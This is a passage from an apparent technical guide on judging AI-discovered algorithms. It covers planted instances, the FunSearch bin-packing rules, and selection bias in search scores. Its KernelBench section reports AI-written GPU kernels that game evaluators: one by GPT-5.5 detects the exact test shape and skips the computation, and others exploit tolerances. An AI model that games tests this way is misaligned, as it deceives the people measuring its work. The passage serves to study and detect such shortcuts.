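One remedy is to hide two opposite assignments, so that each clause has to satisfy both. This rules out two of the eight possible sign patterns for a three-entry clause. Across the remaining six, 9 of the 18 entries agree with each assignment, so counting signs doesn't reveal either one. *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* hides only one assignment, but makes a clause less likely the more of its entries agree with that assignment. The resulting formulas were at least as hard for backtracking solvers as uniform random ones.

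An instance can also be hard for the usual solvers and easy for a different method. *From spin glasses to hard satisfiable formulas* describes planted formulas in which each clause specifies whether an odd or an even number of its three variables are true. Two search-based solvers took exponential time on random formulas of this type. But the clauses are linear equations modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, solves them in about $n^3$ steps. A program that used it would far outperform those solvers on these formulas without being any better at satisfiability in general.

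Bin packing has planted benchmarks too. The OR-Library, a public archive of test problems, includes Falkenauer's triplets, lists of items generated by dividing full bins into three items each. The best packing therefore uses one bin for every three items and wastes no space, so a program can abandon any partial packing as soon as it leaves a gap that the remaining items can't fill exactly. On ordinary lists, that rule could discard the best packing, which may have gaps.

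### Random and structured tours

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through $n$ cities. The most common generator places the cities independently and uniformly at random in a square of area $A$. In 1959 Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley proved that the optimal length, divided by $\sqrt{nA}$, then tends to a constant, which later numerical work put at about 0.7124. For long lists of cities, this gives

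$$L \approx 0.7124\sqrt{nA}.$$

A thousand random cities in a square of side 1 thus have an optimal tour of about 23, almost whatever their positions. A program that has to estimate the optimal length, or decide whether a tour shorter than some limit exists, can usually give a good answer from $n$ and $A$ alone. (This also helps testers, who can estimate how far a program is from the optimum without solving the instance.)

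The formula fails on structured instances. The $n$ holes in a circuit board might form a regular grid with a spacing of 1 and an even number of holes per side. Each step is then at least 1 long, and some tour uses only steps of length 1, so the optimal tour is exactly $n$ long. The area is also close to $n$, so the formula gives about $0.71n$, and the optimal tour is 40% longer than that. When cities are clustered, the formula overestimates the length. If a thousand cities lie in ten groups of a hundred, each in a random square of side 0.01, the optimal tour is around 4 long, but the formula gives 23.

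Programs that build tours can use another regularity of uniformly distributed cities. An optimal tour nearly always links each city to one of its few nearest neighbours, so a program can save a lot of time by considering only the ten nearest. In the clustered example, all ten are in the city's own group, so no permitted link joins one group to another. The program then can't build a tour unless it has a separate rule for such cases.

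### Why fast generators of labelled instances leave some out

A benchmark with yes-or-no questions needs the correct answers, or labels. Computing these with an exact solver can take exponential time, so many generators construct each instance together with its label. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved that any efficient generator of this kind for an NP-hard problem samples from an easier subproblem.

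The theorem assumes that NP and coNP are different classes. NP problems have short, checkable proofs of every "yes" answer, such as a satisfying assignment for SAT, and coNP problems have them for every "no" answer. The assumption means that no proof method gives every unsatisfiable formula a short, checkable proof of unsatisfiability. Nobody has found such a method, and most theorists believe that none exists.

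The proof treats the generator's own random choices as evidence.

1. An efficient generator makes a limited number of random choices $z$ and outputs an instance $w$ with a label.
2. Anyone who has $w$ and $z$ can rerun the generator with the same choices and confirm that it outputs $w$ with that label. So $z$ is a short, checkable proof of the label.
3. This works for "yes" and "no" labels alike, so the task of labelling the generator's outputs is in both NP and coNP.
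4. If that task were NP-hard, then NP and coNP would be equal, contrary to the assumption.

Some valid instances can therefore never appear. If a fast generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula with its label, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof.

Yehuda and colleagues also tested how this can affect an evaluation. Their task was to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then made 99 more pairs from each by rewriting it in ways that preserve the label. A neural network trained on 15 million examples was 94.2% accurate on new pairs from the same procedure. Its accuracy fell on the complete set of 537 million pairs of small queries, even though always answering "no" would have scored above 90% there. It fell further on a balanced set of larger queries, though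 their size may explain part of that drop.

The subproblem can still be hard. Factoring, stated as a yes-or-no problem, is in both NP and coNP, and cryptographers rely on its difficulty for large enough numbers. The theorem does not establish how many instances are missing or whether they matter in practice, and it does not limit what a neural network can learn. It also does not cover generators that leave out the labels. For example, the uniform random 3-SAT generator can produce every formula with three different variables in each clause because it does not label formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Most benchmarks for packing and routing heuristics are also outside the theorem's scope, since they compare bin counts or tour lengths and do not need correct answers.

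Generators that produce labelled instances are still in use. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) builds SAT instances with certified labels, without a solver, and matches them to the structure of a target benchmark. This made data generation orders of magnitude faster and improved the trained networks. However, the paper leaves the hidden community structure of specialised industrial formulas to future work, so a good score on its data would not establish how well a program does on those formulas.

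### GPU kernels that skip the work

Researchers have documented shortcuts of this kind in benchmarks for AI-written code. KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, has 250 tasks in its three main levels. Each task gives the AI system a reference program in PyTorch, a neural network library. The system has to write a GPU kernel, a low-level program for a graphics processor, that produces the same output faster. An evaluator runs both programs on random inputs and accepts small numerical differences between their outputs.

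For some tasks, the output hardly depended on the input. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) removed 45 of the 250 tasks because their outputs were close to zero, varied too little between random inputs or were too uniform. One type of task took the mean of a softmax, which turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive shares that sum to 1. The mean is always $1/n$, so a program can return it without reading the input.

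*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified three tasks whose correct output is always zero. One of them replaces all positive numbers with zero, then all negative numbers. A kernel that just returns zeros is correct for every input and can appear 30 to 200 times faster than the reference. More test inputs can't fix this because the fault is in the task, so the researchers dropped all three tasks.

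Tests whose correct outputs are small create a different loophole. The start-up Wafer described a kernel from its own agent with a reported speedup of 104.89×. The kernel's output was wrong, but the correct softmax values were smaller than the evaluator's tolerance, so almost any small numbers would have passed.

One case in Zhang and colleagues' paper involves ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. All the test inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the input itself. A kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked whether the input had exactly the test's dimensions, 4096 by 393,216. If so, it returned the input unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374×. For any other dimensions it ran a proper ReLU kernel, so testing other shapes would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes but also multiplied the inputs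 by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the negated inputs exposed the shortcut.

The additional inputs also revealed ordinary mistakes. Another GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a formula that loses precision when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

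Fixed shapes are harder to judge, since real systems often run a kernel on one shape millions of times. Zhang and colleagues accept code specialised to one shape as a legitimate optimisation. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that testing on a single input configuration cannot identify general-purpose kernels, and built a benchmark with several configurations per task. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes that developers declare the class of shapes a kernel supports and that testers draw random shapes from it. This makes the disagreement easier to resolve, because developers can declare a single shape for a specialised kernel and it can still pass.

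*Kevin* (2025) noted that the inputs for many tasks were so small that much of the measured time went into launching the kernel instead of running it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the inputs so that most simple tasks take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The new version also repaired tasks whose operations cancelled out and added an optional mixture of input distributions.

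These regularities appear to explain only part of the inflation in the published results. When Lange and colleagues excluded the compromised tasks, their own system's average speedup fell from 3.13× to 1.49×, but 10 of the 19 single-operation tasks on their list had no fault other than an inefficient reference program. Zhang and colleagues' stricter evaluation lowered the best model's average speedup from 1.43× to 0.88×, mostly because it used a faster baseline. On single-operation tasks, the extra inputs alone lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×.

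Developers can also run such checks while the system is running. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reran record-setting kernels on shapes outside the benchmark and on extreme values. Of the kernels it checked, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed.

### Questions to ask of a generator

A reader who has the generator's code can answer most of these questions in an afternoon. Without the code, the best substitute is a few hundred sample instances and a description of the settings.

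1. Who wrote the generator, and for what purpose? Developers who write their own may settle on instances that suit their program without intending to. An independent archive reduces this risk. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CO-Bench*, took most of their 36 problems for AI-written algorithms from the OR-Library, which operations researchers built up over more than 30 years. But an archive has regularities of its own, such as the triplets, and they can occur in both the development and the test instances.
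2. Could the AI system see how the inputs were made? After Zhang and colleagues had applied their stricter tests, four kernels with shortcuts remained among 453 fast ones. They removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and generated the kernels again, and none of those shortcuts still worked.
3. Does the generator produce the answer along with the instance? If so, it may leave traces of the answer, and for an NP-hard problem with yes-or-no labels the theorem above applies.
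4. Does the correct output change with the input? Zhang and colleagues checked this automatically by running each reference program with three random seeds under all four of their input distributions.
5. Which parameters are fixed? Every constant in the code is a candidate, including the ratio of clauses to variables, the smallest item and the number of cities. A claim that omits one of these constants covers more than the test did.
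6. Which valid inputs can the generator never produce, or produce only with negligible probability? For the ReLU task, the answer was every negative number. For a generator of shuffled lists it is, in practice, a list already in order, and for uniform cities it is a map with towns and empty countryside.

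## Work out why the program wins: the bin-packing heuristics found by FunSearch

In one of the two tests of FunSearch's packing rules, bins hold 150 units and no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of less than 20 can never be filled. Best-Fit often leaves such gaps, and FunSearch's evolved rule leaves far fewer large ones. This can't be seen from scores alone, and other researchers had to do a good deal of work on the code to establish when and why the evolved rules win.

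### The published results

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search separately on two kinds of list, and each search produced its own rule. Herrmann and Pallez call the two rules c12 and c14, after the labels on the code in the original supplement.

| | Uniform lists | Weibull lists |
|---|---|---|
| Item sizes | Whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely | Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 45, rounded to whole numbers from 1 to 100 |
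| Bin capacity | 150 | 100 |
| Lists for evolving programs | 20 lists of 120 items | 5 lists of 5,000 items |
| Lists for checking them during development | 20 lists of 250 items | 5 lists of 5,000 items |
| Test lists | OR1 to OR4 from the OR-Library, 20 lists each | 5 lists of 5,000 items, 5 of 10,000 and 1 of 100,000 |
| Best rule | c12 | c14 |

This Weibull distribution has a single peak and a mean of about 40. Small items are uncommon, with about 8% below 20 and 1% below 10.

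The measure is the percentage of bins used in excess of the L2 lower bound, a number of bins that no packing can go below, even one that knows the whole list in advance. These are the results that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published:

| Test lists | First-Fit | Best-Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 (250 items) | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 (500 items) | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
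| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

An OR1 list needs about 49 bins, so the gain is about a quarter of a bin per list, or five bins over all twenty lists. On OR4, where a list needs around 400 bins, the gain is about ten bins per list. On the longest Weibull list, which needs about 40,000 bins, Best-Fit uses about 1,500 more bins than c14. That last row comes from a single list, but the list has so many items that another like it would probably give nearly the same figure.

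Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated the Weibull search ten times, and every run beat both classic rules, so the result does not depend on one lucky search either. The evolved rules averaged 0.44% excess bins on the 10,000-item lists, plus or minus 0.11 percentage points.

The advantage also grows with the length of the list, although c12 evolved on lists of only 120 items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues took this as evidence that the rule generalises across problem sizes. It does generalise to longer lists, but c12's code suggests that it should perform poorly on short ones.

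### How c12 chooses a bin

c12 scores each bin by the space that would remain after adding the item. The highest score wins, and ties go to the earliest bin.

| Space left after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | Between 0.9 and 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available, and it always scores 0.99 because no item on these lists is larger than 100, so it would have at least 50 units left. A bin that would be left with 8 to 21 units scores less, so c12 never chooses it. So if the item fits some bin with 7 units or fewer to spare, c12 picks one of the tightest fits. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have at least 22 units left, which may be a new one.

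The difference from Best-Fit shows up on a list of just four items, 90, 45, 60 and 100.

| Item | Best-Fit | c12 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | opens bin 1 (60 left) | opens bin 1 (60 left) |
| 45 | bin 1 (15 left) | opens bin 2 (105 left) |
| 60 | opens bin 2 (90 left) | bin 1 (0 left) |
| 100 | opens bin 3 (50 left) | bin 2 (5 left) |

Best-Fit puts the 45 into bin 1, leaving a gap of 15 that is too small for any later item. c12 puts the 45 into a second bin instead, and would have lost by two bins to one if the list had ended there. With c12, the 60 then fills bin 1 exactly and the 100 nearly fills bin 2, so it finishes with two bins, while Best-Fit needs three.

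Herrmann and Pallez attribute c12's advantage to two features of the lists. No item is small enough to fill a gap of less than 20, so the larger of these gaps are worth avoiding. Many more items are still to come, so a bin that c12 leaves open will probably get a better fit later. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already pointed out the first feature in their supplement, noting that Best-Fit can leave gaps of 18 or 19 that will never be filled.

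A rough calculation shows how much the second feature matters. A bin with 60 units left gets a tight fit from any item between 53 and 60, which is 8 of the 81 possible sizes. The chance that none of the next five items is in that range is about 60%, but for the next fifty it is about half a percent. (Some of these items will go to other open bins, so the real wait is longer.) When the list ends, some bins still have not received an item that fits tightly. On a long list these bins are a small share of the total, but on a short one they can waste more space than the rule has saved.

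Herrmann and Pallez tested random lists from the same generator and found that Best-Fit does better than c12 on average below about 90 items. The OR1 lists have 120 items, not far above that point, which would explain why c12's gain on them is so small. On 1,000 lists of 500 items, c12 used 2.0% fewer bins than Best-Fit. The published OR3 figures imply a saving of 2.1%, so this independent test supports the original result.

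They also tried a simplified version, which uses Best-Fit for tight fits and First-Fit for bins with more than 21 units to spare. It used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of the lists and differed by one bin on the rest. The finer distinctions in c12's table of scores therefore have very little effect on the number of bins used.

Best-Fit is near-optimal on long lists when item sizes are uniform between zero and a full bin. Here the sizes range from 20 to 100, and Best-Fit still wastes about 5% on lists of a thousand items. c12 improves on Best-Fit by reducing that waste.

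### Decoding c14

The rule for the Weibull lists is only a few lines long, but it is much harder to understand. Let $s$ be the size of the item, $b$ the space left in a bin before adding it, and $c$ the largest space left in any bin, which is 100 as long as some bin is empty. c14 works in three steps.

1. For every bin with enough room, it calculates

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(b-c)^2}{s} + \frac{b^2}{s^2} + \frac{b^2}{s^3}.$$

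2. It makes this number negative unless the item fits the bin exactly.
3. From each bin's score, it subtracts the step 2 score of the bin before it in the program's list of bins.

On these lists $f$ nearly always falls as a bin gets emptier, so a rule that stopped after step 2 would use an exact fit if there was one and otherwise open a new bin. Step 3 is odd because it makes a bin's score depend on the bin that happens to be next to it.

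For example, suppose an item of size 50 arrives when two bins are open, one with 60 units left and one with 75. The values of $f$ are 33.5 for the first, 14.8 for the second and 4.1 for an empty bin. If the bins are stored in the order 60, 75, empty, then the bin with 75 gets −14.8 + 33.5 = 18.7 and the empty one gets −4.1 + 14.8 = 10.7. The bin with 60 has a negative score, so the item goes into the bin with 75. If the order is 75, 60, empty, both open bins have negative scores and the empty one gets −4.1 + 33.5 = 29.4, so c14 opens a new bin even though only the order of the bins has changed.

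Herrmann and Pallez gave up on explaining c14 from its code alone and studied its behaviour. Because the formula favours emptier bins, they compared it with Worst-Fit, which puts each item into the emptiest open bin that can hold it. They ran both on 50,000 Weibull items and recorded every decision. When both rules used an open bin, they usually picked the same one. The main difference was that c14 often opened a new bin when Worst-Fit did not. In those cases, Worst-Fit's choice would usually have left less than about 20 units free in the bin.

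They summarize c14 as taking an exact fit if one exists, otherwise using Worst-Fit among bins that would have more than about 20 units left, and otherwise opening a new bin. This is close to c12's strategy, and it suits the Weibull lists for similar reasons, since few items are small and the lists are long. c14 does even worse than c12 on short lists. The summary is only approximate. In the second order of the example above, the bin with 75 would have had 25 units left, but c14 still opened a new one.

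The threshold of about 20 appears nowhere in c14's code. Herrmann and Pallez argue that c14 is therefore not interpretable, because a reader could not have predicted from the code that it would beat Best-Fit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had claimed only that FunSearch's programs tend to be easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. c12 meets both standards reasonably well, but c14 meets the weaker one at best, since Herrmann and Pallez needed scheduling expertise and several failed attempts to work out what it does.

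### A rule with two thresholds

Once the strategy was clear, Herrmann and Pallez wrote it as a simple rule with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. (This $b$ is a threshold and has nothing to do with the $b$ in c14's formula.)

1. If some bin would have at most $a$ units left, put the item into the one with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins that would have at least about $b$ units left, and choose among them with First-Fit, Best-Fit or Worst-Fit.
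3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They tried different values of $a$ and $b$ for each distribution and compared the best settings with the evolved rules over 1,000 lists.

| Lists | Method in step 2 | $a$ | $b$ | Average gain over Best-Fit | Average gain over the evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | First-Fit | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% (c12) |
| Weibull | Worst-Fit | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% (c14) |

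On the uniform lists of 500 items each, the gain over c12 is about one and a half bins out of more than 200. On the Weibull lists, the simple rule and c14 perform almost equally well. The simple rule also beat the rule from *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) by 0.15%. That later system also evolved its rule on five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. Its rule combines exponentials and square roots and is not much easier to explain than c14.

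All of these experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples from a language model. Several other pairs of thresholds did about as well as the best ones, so the result does not depend on one lucky setting. The original comparison was with Best-Fit, which has no settings to tune. The advantage of c12 and c14 disappears when they are compared with a simple rule tuned to the same data.

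The comparison of how much computation each approach used is less fair than it looks, because the two researchers already had the evolved rules when they started. They acknowledge that it may have helped to know in advance that something better than Best-Fit existed.

### Lists on which c12 loses

c12's strategy depends on features of the lists, and it is easy to construct lists that lack them. Suppose every item has size 10 and bins still hold 150. c12 adds items to the first bin until it contains twelve, with 30 units left. A thirteenth item would leave 20 units, which c12 scores at 0.98. It scores an empty bin at 0.99, so it opens a new one. It never returns to the old bin, because every later item would also leave a gap of 20 there. Each bin ends up with twelve items, although fifteen fit.

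Best-Fit fills each bin exactly with fifteen items, so it packs a list of 180 items into 12 bins, which is optimal. c12 uses 15 bins, or 25% more. The excess is still 25% for longer lists with a multiple of 180 items, because c12 avoids leaving a gap of 20, even though two more items would fill it.

Items of size 10 are outside the range on which c12 evolved, but it can do even worse inside that range. Suppose all the sizes lie between 65 and 71. Any two items then total 130 to 142, which would leave a gap of 8 to 20, so c12 never puts two in the same bin. Best-Fit puts two in each, which is the best possible because three do not fit. If the number of items is even, c12 uses twice as many bins as Best-Fit.

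This time the gap of 20 really is useless, because no item on the list could fill it. c12 loses because it keeps half-empty bins open for a tighter fit that never comes. So its strategy depends on a third feature, a mix of sizes in which tight fits turn up often enough. The uniform generator can produce a list whose sizes all fall between 65 and 71, but for 120 items the probability is about 1 in $10^{127}$, so tests on random lists from that generator would not find the problem.

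The two-threshold rule has the same weaknesses. With $a = 5$ and $b = 24$, it also puts only twelve items of size 10 into a bin and only one item of size 65 to 71. But its settings make the cause easy to see and to fix, and lowering $b$ to 8 repairs both cases. Herrmann and Pallez are open about this. They describe their rule with fixed thresholds as just as specialised as the evolved ones, and they credit it with generality only because a user can quickly retune it. On the other uniform and Weibull distributions they tried, which they stress were a limited selection, the retuned rule beat c12, c14 and the classic heuristics. (Sim, Renau and Hart had already shown in a separate benchmark that the evolved rules often do poorly on other data.)

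### Was it a discovery?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that their packing algorithms improve on traditional ones for "well-studied distributions of interest". The OR-Library's lists have been a standard benchmark since 1990. For the Weibull lists, they cited earlier work that used Weibull distributions to model real scheduling problems, and took the distribution's parameters from a paper on online packing. As baselines, they chose First-Fit and Best-Fit over rules that have better worst-case guarantees but often perform poorly in practice.

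Herrmann and Pallez reply that nobody had studied this problem. Theoretical work on online packing of random items usually assumes that the packer doesn't know the distribution. In studies where the packer does know it, Herrmann and Pallez found almost only uniform distributions that start at zero, and none with a positive minimum size or a Weibull shape. They suggest that other researchers may not have thought the question important, or may have solved it and considered the answer too simple to publish. In their view, a better result on a problem nobody had worked on is weak evidence of a discovery.

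Both sides are partly right, because the lists were well studied, but mostly for a different problem. Özcan and Parkes (2011), in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, remarked that similar lists in the OR-Library were designed for testing offline algorithms, which see all the items in advance.

The same paper is also a counterexample to the critics' claim about earlier work. Özcan and Parkes evolved online packing rules for known uniform distributions with a positive minimum size, such as 5 to 10 with bins of 20, and 10 to 20 with bins of 40. Each rule was a table with a score for every combination of item size and remaining space, and ties went to the earliest bin. Their rules beat First-Fit and Best-Fit on new lists of 100,000 items, and each training run took around a minute. They did not use FunSearch's sizes of 20 to 100 with bins of 150, but a table like theirs could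 have represented c12 twelve years earlier, because c12's score depends only on the item's size and the space in the bin. Neither the FunSearch paper nor its critics cite this work.

Their simplest case has bins of size 6 and items of size 2 or 3. Putting a 2 and a 3 together leaves a gap of 1 that no item can fill. A rule that keeps the two sizes in separate bins wastes almost nothing on a long list, because every bin except the last of each kind is full. As with c12, opening a new bin now to avoid a useless gap is worthwhile if enough suitable items follow.

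*CHAMP* (Asta, Özcan and Parkes, 2016), a later paper from the same line of research, explicitly described its rules as specialised. It argued that users tend to have inputs with particular characteristics and would benefit from an easy way to produce a rule that exploits them. There would have been much less dispute over FunSearch's packing results if they had also been presented as specialised rules.

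The larger dispute is over the words "mathematical discoveries" in the title of the FunSearch paper. Herrmann and Pallez reserve the term for new and significant results that add conceptual understanding, and conclude that the packing rules fall short. They add that later systems surpassed c14 on the same Weibull lists without anyone calling that a mathematical discovery. Their objection is reasonable for bin packing, but the paper's abstract ties its claim about "established open problems" to the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics on which FunSearch improved the best known results. The abstract presents bin packing more modestly, as a demonstration that the method also works on an algorithmic problem.

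Soon after publication, the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a related doubt in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). He pointed out that FunSearch does not tell the language model what problem it is working on (although the published packing functions include a short description that mentions items and bins). The model therefore probably produced many variations, of which the evaluator kept those that packed well, and is unlikely to have reasoned its way to the strategy of avoiding useless gaps. Romera-Paredes and colleagues similarly describe the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Davis also wrote that he could not determine whether First-Fit and Best-Fit were the state of the art, which is a fair question about any claim to have beaten them.

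Herrmann and Pallez concede that using language models in this kind of search is an original idea worth investigating, and that it can be useful in applied settings to generate competitive heuristics without expert knowledge. They also note that their study followed the process FunSearch's creators had proposed, in which the system suggests a program and researchers examine it for useful features. Their examination produced a rule that is simpler than c12 and c14 and at least as good on those two programs' own distributions.

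## Test on fresh instances and against a baseline tuned on the same data

FunSearch kept the best of about a million samples, and the best score in so large a group is partly luck. Suppose each of a million programs has an even chance of beating Best-Fit on any given list, independently of the others. The expected number that beat it on all 20 lists of an evaluator is $10^6/2^{20}$, or about 0.95. A search among programs no better than Best-Fit would therefore more likely than not find one with a perfect record, and that program would beat Best-Fit on only half of new lists, on average.

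### Why the winning score is too high

A deterministic packing rule gets the same score every time the evaluator runs it, but it would have got a different score on a different sample of lists. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of this sampling noise. If $N$ programs have equal merit and their errors are independent and roughly normal, a fraction of about $e^{-t^2/2}$ score more than $t$ standard deviations too high. The expected number of such programs falls to one when $t = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so the best score exceeds the truth by roughly

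$$s\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

For a million candidates the formula gives 5.3$s$, while the exact average is about 4.9$s$. The formula is less accurate for small groups. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives 1.67$s$ for four candidates, when the exact average is about 1.03$s$.

The bias depends much more on the number of instances than on the number of candidates searched. Going from a million candidates to a billion raises the multiplier only from 5.3 to 6.4, while using four times as many instances halves $s$.

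Candidates in a real search also differ in merit, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If their true merits have standard deviation $\tau$, then on average a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + s^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average candidate is genuine. Late in a search, when most candidates are small variations on one good program, $\tau$ may be far smaller than $s$, in which case most of the apparent progress is noise. When Hu and Tang scored batches of four candidates on 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was genuine, depending on the task and model.

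None of this affects a program that someone chose beforehand. *BRIDGE* (2026) explains that the score of a single fixed candidate is unbiased, and that the bias appears when someone picks the best of many noisy scores and reports that same score.

### How many instances a guarantee needs

Let $\mu(p)$ be the expected score of program $p$ under the distribution, and $F(p)$ its mean score on $m$ independent instances, with all scores between 0 and 1. For a program fixed before the test, Hoeffding's bound states that

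$$\Pr\left[\,|F(p) - \mu(p)| \ge \varepsilon\,\right] \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

To be 95% sure that the error is below 0.05, a tester needs $m = \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2)$, or about 740 instances.

An evolved program's development score needs a different bound, because the search used those very instances to find it. The description-length bound handles this by covering every possible program at once. It gives a program of $L$ bits a failure probability of $\delta/2^L$, so longer programs get smaller allowances. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, these allowances add up to at most $\delta$. (Any way of writing programs can meet this condition at a cost of $2\log_2 L + 1$ extra bits, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), which is about 20 bits for a program of 800.) With probability at least $1-\delta$, every program then satisfies

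$$|F(p) - \mu(p)| \le \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A program of 800 bits is about 100 characters of code. With 20 instances and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 3.7, which is too large to be informative because scores run from 0 to 1. Lowering the margin to 0.05 takes about 110,000 instances, roughly 150 times as many as the single test of a finished program requires.

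A stronger version applies to yes-or-no tasks when the program makes no mistakes on the sample. The formula in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) then gives a sample size of about 11,000 instances for an error rate below 0.05. The formula doesn't apply to packing rules, because their answers vary in quality rather than being right or wrong.

These numbers are pessimistic for several reasons. The description-length bound covers every 800-bit program, including any that happen to suit the 20 lists perfectly and no others, but a search tries only a tiny fraction of them. The number of instances needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) notes, so a million candidates fixed in advance would need only about 3,500 instances. An evolutionary search doesn't fix its candidates in advance, however, since it uses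 early scores to write later programs. Candidates also tend to resemble one another, so their errors are far from independent. In automated machine-learning searches, *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured a selection bias of 0.27 percentage points where the $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ formula gave 1.30, though part of the difference is because the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Finally, Hoeffding's bound allows for scores that vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. If the standard deviation between instances is only 0.1, about 16 instances give the same margin for a fixed program.

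A large bound is therefore no evidence that a program has overfitted. It means that the development score can't rule this out.

### Measured gaps between search scores and fresh scores

Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that four search systems had evolved for heuristic optimisation contests and rescored them on the contests' private test sets. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private test, while the program from ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The rates are rough because the sample had only 30 pairs of run and problem, but a rising public score was clearly an unreliable sign of progress.

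Hu and Tang provide more precise measurements, although their searches rewrote instructions for language models instead of programs. In a pre-registered experiment, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on 600 fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the search reused 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. They also tested GEPA, a published optimiser, starting from the best instruction it had already found:

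| Task | Selection questions | Reported improvement (points) | Improvement on fresh questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying general questions (TREC) | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Classifying general questions (TREC) | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

When GEPA started from a weak instruction and used 16 questions, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. The overstatement was nearly as large as in the table, but about half of the reported gain was real because the weak instruction left more room to improve.

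A drop on new instances can also mean that they are harder. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) evolved programs that answer competition mathematics questions by calling a language model several times. The selected programs' accuracy fell by more than 10% from the 2024 competition to the 2025 one. The accuracy of simple majority voting, which was not chosen by a search, fell by about 5%, so harder questions may explain up to half of the drop. Running an unselected baseline on both sets is an easy way to separate the effect of harder questions from overfitting.

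### Splitting the instances and comparing programs

A sound test uses three sets of instances with no overlap.

1. The search scores its candidates on the development set, as often as it likes.
2. The developers score a few finalists on the selection set and choose one. Even this choice introduces some bias, about 1.5$s$ for ten equal finalists.
3. They freeze the program and run it once on the final set, along with the baselines. This is the result to report.

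If the final result prompts a change to the program, the final test set has become part of development. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) draws the same conclusion and requires fresh data for the revised version. This is easy with an instance generator, because a new random seed produces new lists. Recorded data is scarcer, but it can be split repeatedly. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) splits a benchmark at random, ranks models on one half and scores the winners on the other, and repeats this 200 times. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also averages over repeated splits. But different splits can produce different winners, so the average describes the selection procedure and may not match the performance of the program a user will run.

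FunSearch's packing experiments kept these sets separate, and c12's gain held up when Herrmann and Pallez tested it on new lists from the same generator. Selection bias is therefore not a good explanation for c12's advantage on these lists, though c12 may still be weak on other kinds.

Holding instances back makes the reported gain more accurate but does not necessarily produce a better program. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a candidate on half of the selection questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Its final results were no better than those of a search that accepted every apparent improvement. Using 64 fresh questions only to score the first and last versions removed the average bias in the reported gain, using a tenth of the search's evaluation budget. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a final set also has to be large enough to detect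 the gain in question.

#### Comparing instance by instance

A margin of 0.05 is too coarse for the packing results, because c12's published lead over Best-Fit ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Running both programs on the same lists and analysing the difference on each list is far more precise, because much of the variation between lists affects both programs equally.

Herrmann and Pallez's simplified version of c12, which differed from c12 by one bin on 31.2% of lists and otherwise tied with it, can serve as an example. For differences of this kind, the variance of the mean difference is

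$$\frac{q - \Delta^2}{m},$$

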